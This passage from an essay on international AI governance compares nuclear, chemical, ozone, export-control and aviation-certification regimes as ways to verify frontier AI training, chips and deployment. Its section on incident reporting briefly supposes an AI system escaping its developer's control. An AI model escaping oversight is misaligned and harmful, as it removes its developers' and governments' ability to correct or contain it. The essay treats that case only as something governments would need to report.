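Belfield's proposal, one of the plans Ansari describes, begins with national rules. A company would have to notify its government before a frontier training run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, protect the weights, report how it uses its data centres, and pass independent tests before releasing a model.

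An auditor could check the usage reports by sending cryptographic challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that is busy with an undeclared run may fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing else about what it is computing. If 5% of the chips in a data centre were busy with undeclared runs and never answered, challenging 59 chips at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But chips doing declared work may be just as slow to answer, so the method depends on the accuracy of the usage reports the auditor compares the results with.

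An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would share the benefits of the technology and develop safeguards. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and reaching trial inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would then restrict advanced chips to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. The agreement would begin with a unique number for every chip and a registry, followed by random audits and, later, security features on the chips.

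Under this plan, inspectors could count chips, and exporters could withhold them from a country that broke the rules. Exporters would have leverage over states that want chips, much as the United States had leverage over tanker owners who needed its ports. To get chips, a state would have to accept rules on training and release that would otherwise be only promises. But this leverage lasts only as long as the exporters stay ahead, and China's market has already largely switched to domestic chips.

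An agreement in which today's chip-making countries decide who may import chips also looks much like the Baruch Plan as the Soviet Union saw it. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that clubs of advanced states can deepen global inequality, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear regime.

Timing is another difficulty, since Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. In 2024 he described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, but within two years Anthropic had trained most of its new models with less.

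### Which nuclear tools would carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a study presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" treat the agency as a whole. Some of the tools deal with information that states report, some with information that inspectors collect themselves, and the rest with outside information such as news and tips from other governments. For each tool, Krawec looks for an AI counterpart and considers how hard it would be to build, whether it needs cooperation among states, who would support it and how long it would take.

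Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but several do not. Krawec discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Measures material? | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | No | A shared database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reporting | Not by itself | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium, because it depends on companies' willingness |
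| Physical inventory list | Yes | Data centres submit a confidential list of all their hardware | Low, because no organisation can demand it |

The public database takes little work to run. Software collects new material twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking it.

The inventory's low rating is due to political rather than technical obstacles. In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant can measure plutonium only to within a margin of error, whereas chips are separate items that manufacturers can number, so the records should match a physical count exactly. An inventory would still not show how the chips were being used.

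The tools that need no authority are also the easiest to evade, since a government or company with a secret project will not announce it. Public information is most valuable to the IAEA as a check on declarations and measurements. An AI database with no inventory to check it against could still track trends and incidents, but it would be poor evidence that nobody was cheating.

### What inspection cannot settle

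Brundage expects inspectors to have most trouble with the "last mile". An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but the top hundred would be much harder. Inspectors might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, giving other governments time to respond, but some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds. AI auditors might help inspectors keep up, though Brundage says nobody knows which risks they could help with.

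Accurate inspection may not prevent a conflict either. As Brundage notes, hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) draws a similar lesson from Iran, Syria and Russia. It builds on a comparison of five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The IAEA and the OPCW can inspect and report, but they rely on the Security Council and individual governments for serious penalties. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation after the American government concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Enforcement would be at least as hard for AI, because it would need the support of the United States and China, which own most of the computing power.

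Wasil still considers inspection valuable, and argues that an AI agreement only has to last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. Even 10 years is a long time for a rule based on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^18 after 10 years, which a single chip could do in little more than an hour at the speed assumed earlier. The trend would probably slow long before that, especially if states restricted research and large experiments. But an agreement meant to last for decades could not rely on counting chips alone.

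### Whether the United States and China would agree

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

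Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size on certain chips, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would compare with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for access. The agreement would be meant to prevent surprises, not to cap capability, so it would require much less of both countries than a halt would.

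Even this modest agreement runs into problems that make one another worse. Detailed records give each side more assurance about the other but expose more of its own secrets. If the parties blur the records to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand more access. Better AI tools help analysts catch cheating, but they also help them infer things that nobody agreed to disclose. American officials had a similar worry about drug companies' secrets when they rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001.

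The two governments would also have to want an agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each government. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* holds that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

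Whether restraint is rational depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a race is worth 1, holding back alone is worth 0, and racing alone is worth T. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it does at least as well by holding back too when

3p ≥ Tp + (1 − p)

If T is below 3, a state should hold back when it thinks the probability p that the other will hold back is at least 1 / (4 − T). If T is 2 because racing alone is also dangerous for the racer, that threshold is 50%. Inspection can help here by raising p. But if T is 5, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does.

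In the earlier example of a repeated agreement, retaliation could make cooperation worthwhile even with T at 5. That may not work for AI, because a permanent lead would leave no later years in which to retaliate. Daley likewise says his agreement is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and he adds that verification cannot create a common interest where none exists.

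### Certification, as in civil aviation

People who reject the nuclear model often prefer to regulate AI as a product. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases and audits like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and the AI Frontiers article includes the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) among its models. Product rules would govern the release of AI models, which companies now mostly decide for themselves. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that a laboratory's decision whether to release an advanced model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

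Aviation authorities control which aircraft may fly. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A national authority tests each new design against its own rules before certifying it, then certifies that each aircraft conforms to the design. Other states must recognise the certificate if the rules behind it meet the international minimum. ICAO audits the national authorities but cannot ground an aircraft, though individual states can do so by closing their airspace to it.

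A certification system like this would suit AI in one important way, because certifiers look at how a product performs, so cheaper training would not weaken their rules as it weakens a compute threshold. Certifiers also require the manufacturer to show that its design is safe. Hatz found the same principle, called "affirmative safety", in proposals based on nuclear power regulation.

Aircraft certification fits frontier AI poorly in other ways. An airliner has to land, and officials can then inspect it, but a model can reach foreign users over the internet without passing through any checkpoint. An aircraft keeps its certified design until someone applies to change it, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. Certification would therefore suit hosted models much better than published ones. It also comes after training, which is too late if Barnett is right that a company could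 not prove it had deleted a dangerous model.

Certifiers can also come to depend on the companies they check. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and many other countries did so before the United States. States that no longer trusted the American certificate could still protect themselves by banning the aircraft from their airspace. Governments could not keep out an AI model in the same way once its weights were public.

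### Five types of regime and four parts of AI

The table shows whether each type of regime's main instrument would have a control point in each part of AI, and why. The judgements are based on the arguments above and the earlier case histories. "Certification" means the kind used in civil aviation.

| Part of AI | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons | Ozone | Export-control groups | Certification |
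|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes: inspectors can count them in declared data centres | Partly: large users could declare them, but the harm depends on what they run | Yes: few factories make them, so states could cap production | Yes: each shipment can require a licence | Partly: an authority could certify a data centre, but not everything its customers run |
| Weights | No: a thief's copy leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance | Partly: a ban on harmful purposes covers any file, but nobody can verify that every copy is gone | No: everyone who has a copy can produce more | Partly: a licence can stop a transfer before publication but not after | Partly: an authority can certify one version, but a holder can alter it |
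| Algorithms | Barely: states could declare research, but there is no material to check | Barely: a ban could cover research with a harmful purpose, but most has none | No: ideas have no production or customs figures | Partly: licences can cover unpublished know-how | Barely: certifiers can review one company's methods but cannot stop others from using them |
| Deployment | No: a count of chips does not show how people use a model | Yes: a ban on harmful purposes covers any model, but mostly after the harm | No: the harm does not depend on how many copies a company sells | Partly: a licence can exclude some users of a hosted model | Yes, for hosted models: the company needs approval before release |

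No type of regime has a good control point for all four parts of frontier AI. Only chips have at least a partial control point under every type, and algorithms have the weakest control points. Export-control groups have at least some control over each part, but they need the main suppliers as members. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and Russia can block its decisions because it is a member and the group decides by consensus.

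A regime also needs more than a control point to fit a problem. States could cap chips with much the same formula they used for CFCs, but AI developers have no substitute for chips, whereas CFC makers had something else to sell. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, cites the Montreal Protocol, the NPT and the weapons conventions as signs that states have done similar things before, but warns against treating such a treaty as normal.

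Unlike the other instruments, the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention does not go out of date when the technology changes, because it bans purposes. However, the criterion made the poisoning of Navalny illegal but did not prevent it. AI models are also harder to sort by purpose than chemicals, since the same hosted model may answer a medical student and a poisoner at the same time.

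Controlling algorithms may require a rule that none of the five regime types provides. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty, would restrict research itself, including work on more efficient training and on training with consumer hardware, but inspectors would have very little to look at. The companion *Article IX* suggests people as a possible control point, citing an estimate by the head of Amazon's AGI research lab that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

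A government could keep track of 150 people, but that figure is one executive's view of how many can be trusted with a lot of money, and fewer people meet that standard than know enough to help a rival project. These people also spread their knowledge whenever they publish, teach or change jobs. And because researchers have rights, limits on where they may work would meet objections that a chip registry would not.

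### Dividing the work among several regimes

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect several institutions with different functions instead of a single agency. The table supports some such division. Export licences and a registry suit chips, inspectors could monitor large training runs, and certifying authorities could approve hosted models before release. A ban on harmful purposes could apply to all three.

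The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* divides AI by risk instead. Under its proposal, low-risk systems would need no coordinated international rules, while higher-risk ones would need licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop extremely risky ones until adequate safety measures existed. The proposal also separates political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring, research and dispute settlement. To use this scheme, regulators would have to know how risky a system is before anyone builds it, and the lack of that knowledge also makes compute thresholds hard to set.

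AI incidents may need another model. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Viruses can't be counted the way inspectors count nuclear material, so the International Health Regulations set rules for what governments do. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Governments could have a similar duty to report an AI system that escapes its developer's control, though a government that fears the consequences of reporting has a reason to delay.

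Splitting the work has drawbacks. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing information from all its sources. If one body held the chip registry and another held the test results, both might fail to notice that a company had trained a model and never submitted it for testing. The confidentiality that makes companies willing to report would also make it harder for the two bodies to share information.

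One regime can also shift a problem onto another. The ozone regime did this with HFCs, and states corrected it only with the Kigali Amendment, 19 years after the Kyoto Protocol. For AI, strict certification of hosted models could encourage developers to publish their weights if no rule covered publication. The main advantage of dividing the work among regimes is that states can begin with the parts they already agree on, and one failed negotiation need not stop the others.

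### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The main controls on anything physical were still national export rules on chips and chipmaking equipment. No treaty requires the governments that impose these rules to coordinate, and China, the rules' main target, is not a party to them.

Most international steps on AI were promises about conduct or forums for discussion. In July 2026 the UN opened a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva for governments, companies, academics and civil society (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a "simple framework" that included a US-led forum. Chesterman and Hall call his proposal "not nothing" but want the UN meetings to begin building a global agency (*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, 2026).

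The White House and several leading AI companies also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is voluntary and backed by no government except that of the US. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. According to Global Issues, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had written in September that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient".

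Trade treaties show that promises about conduct can work, but in trade, exporters quickly notice when a foreign government raises a tariff. Neither the Geneva dialogue nor the Joint Commitment gives one government a way to check what happens in another country's AI laboratories.
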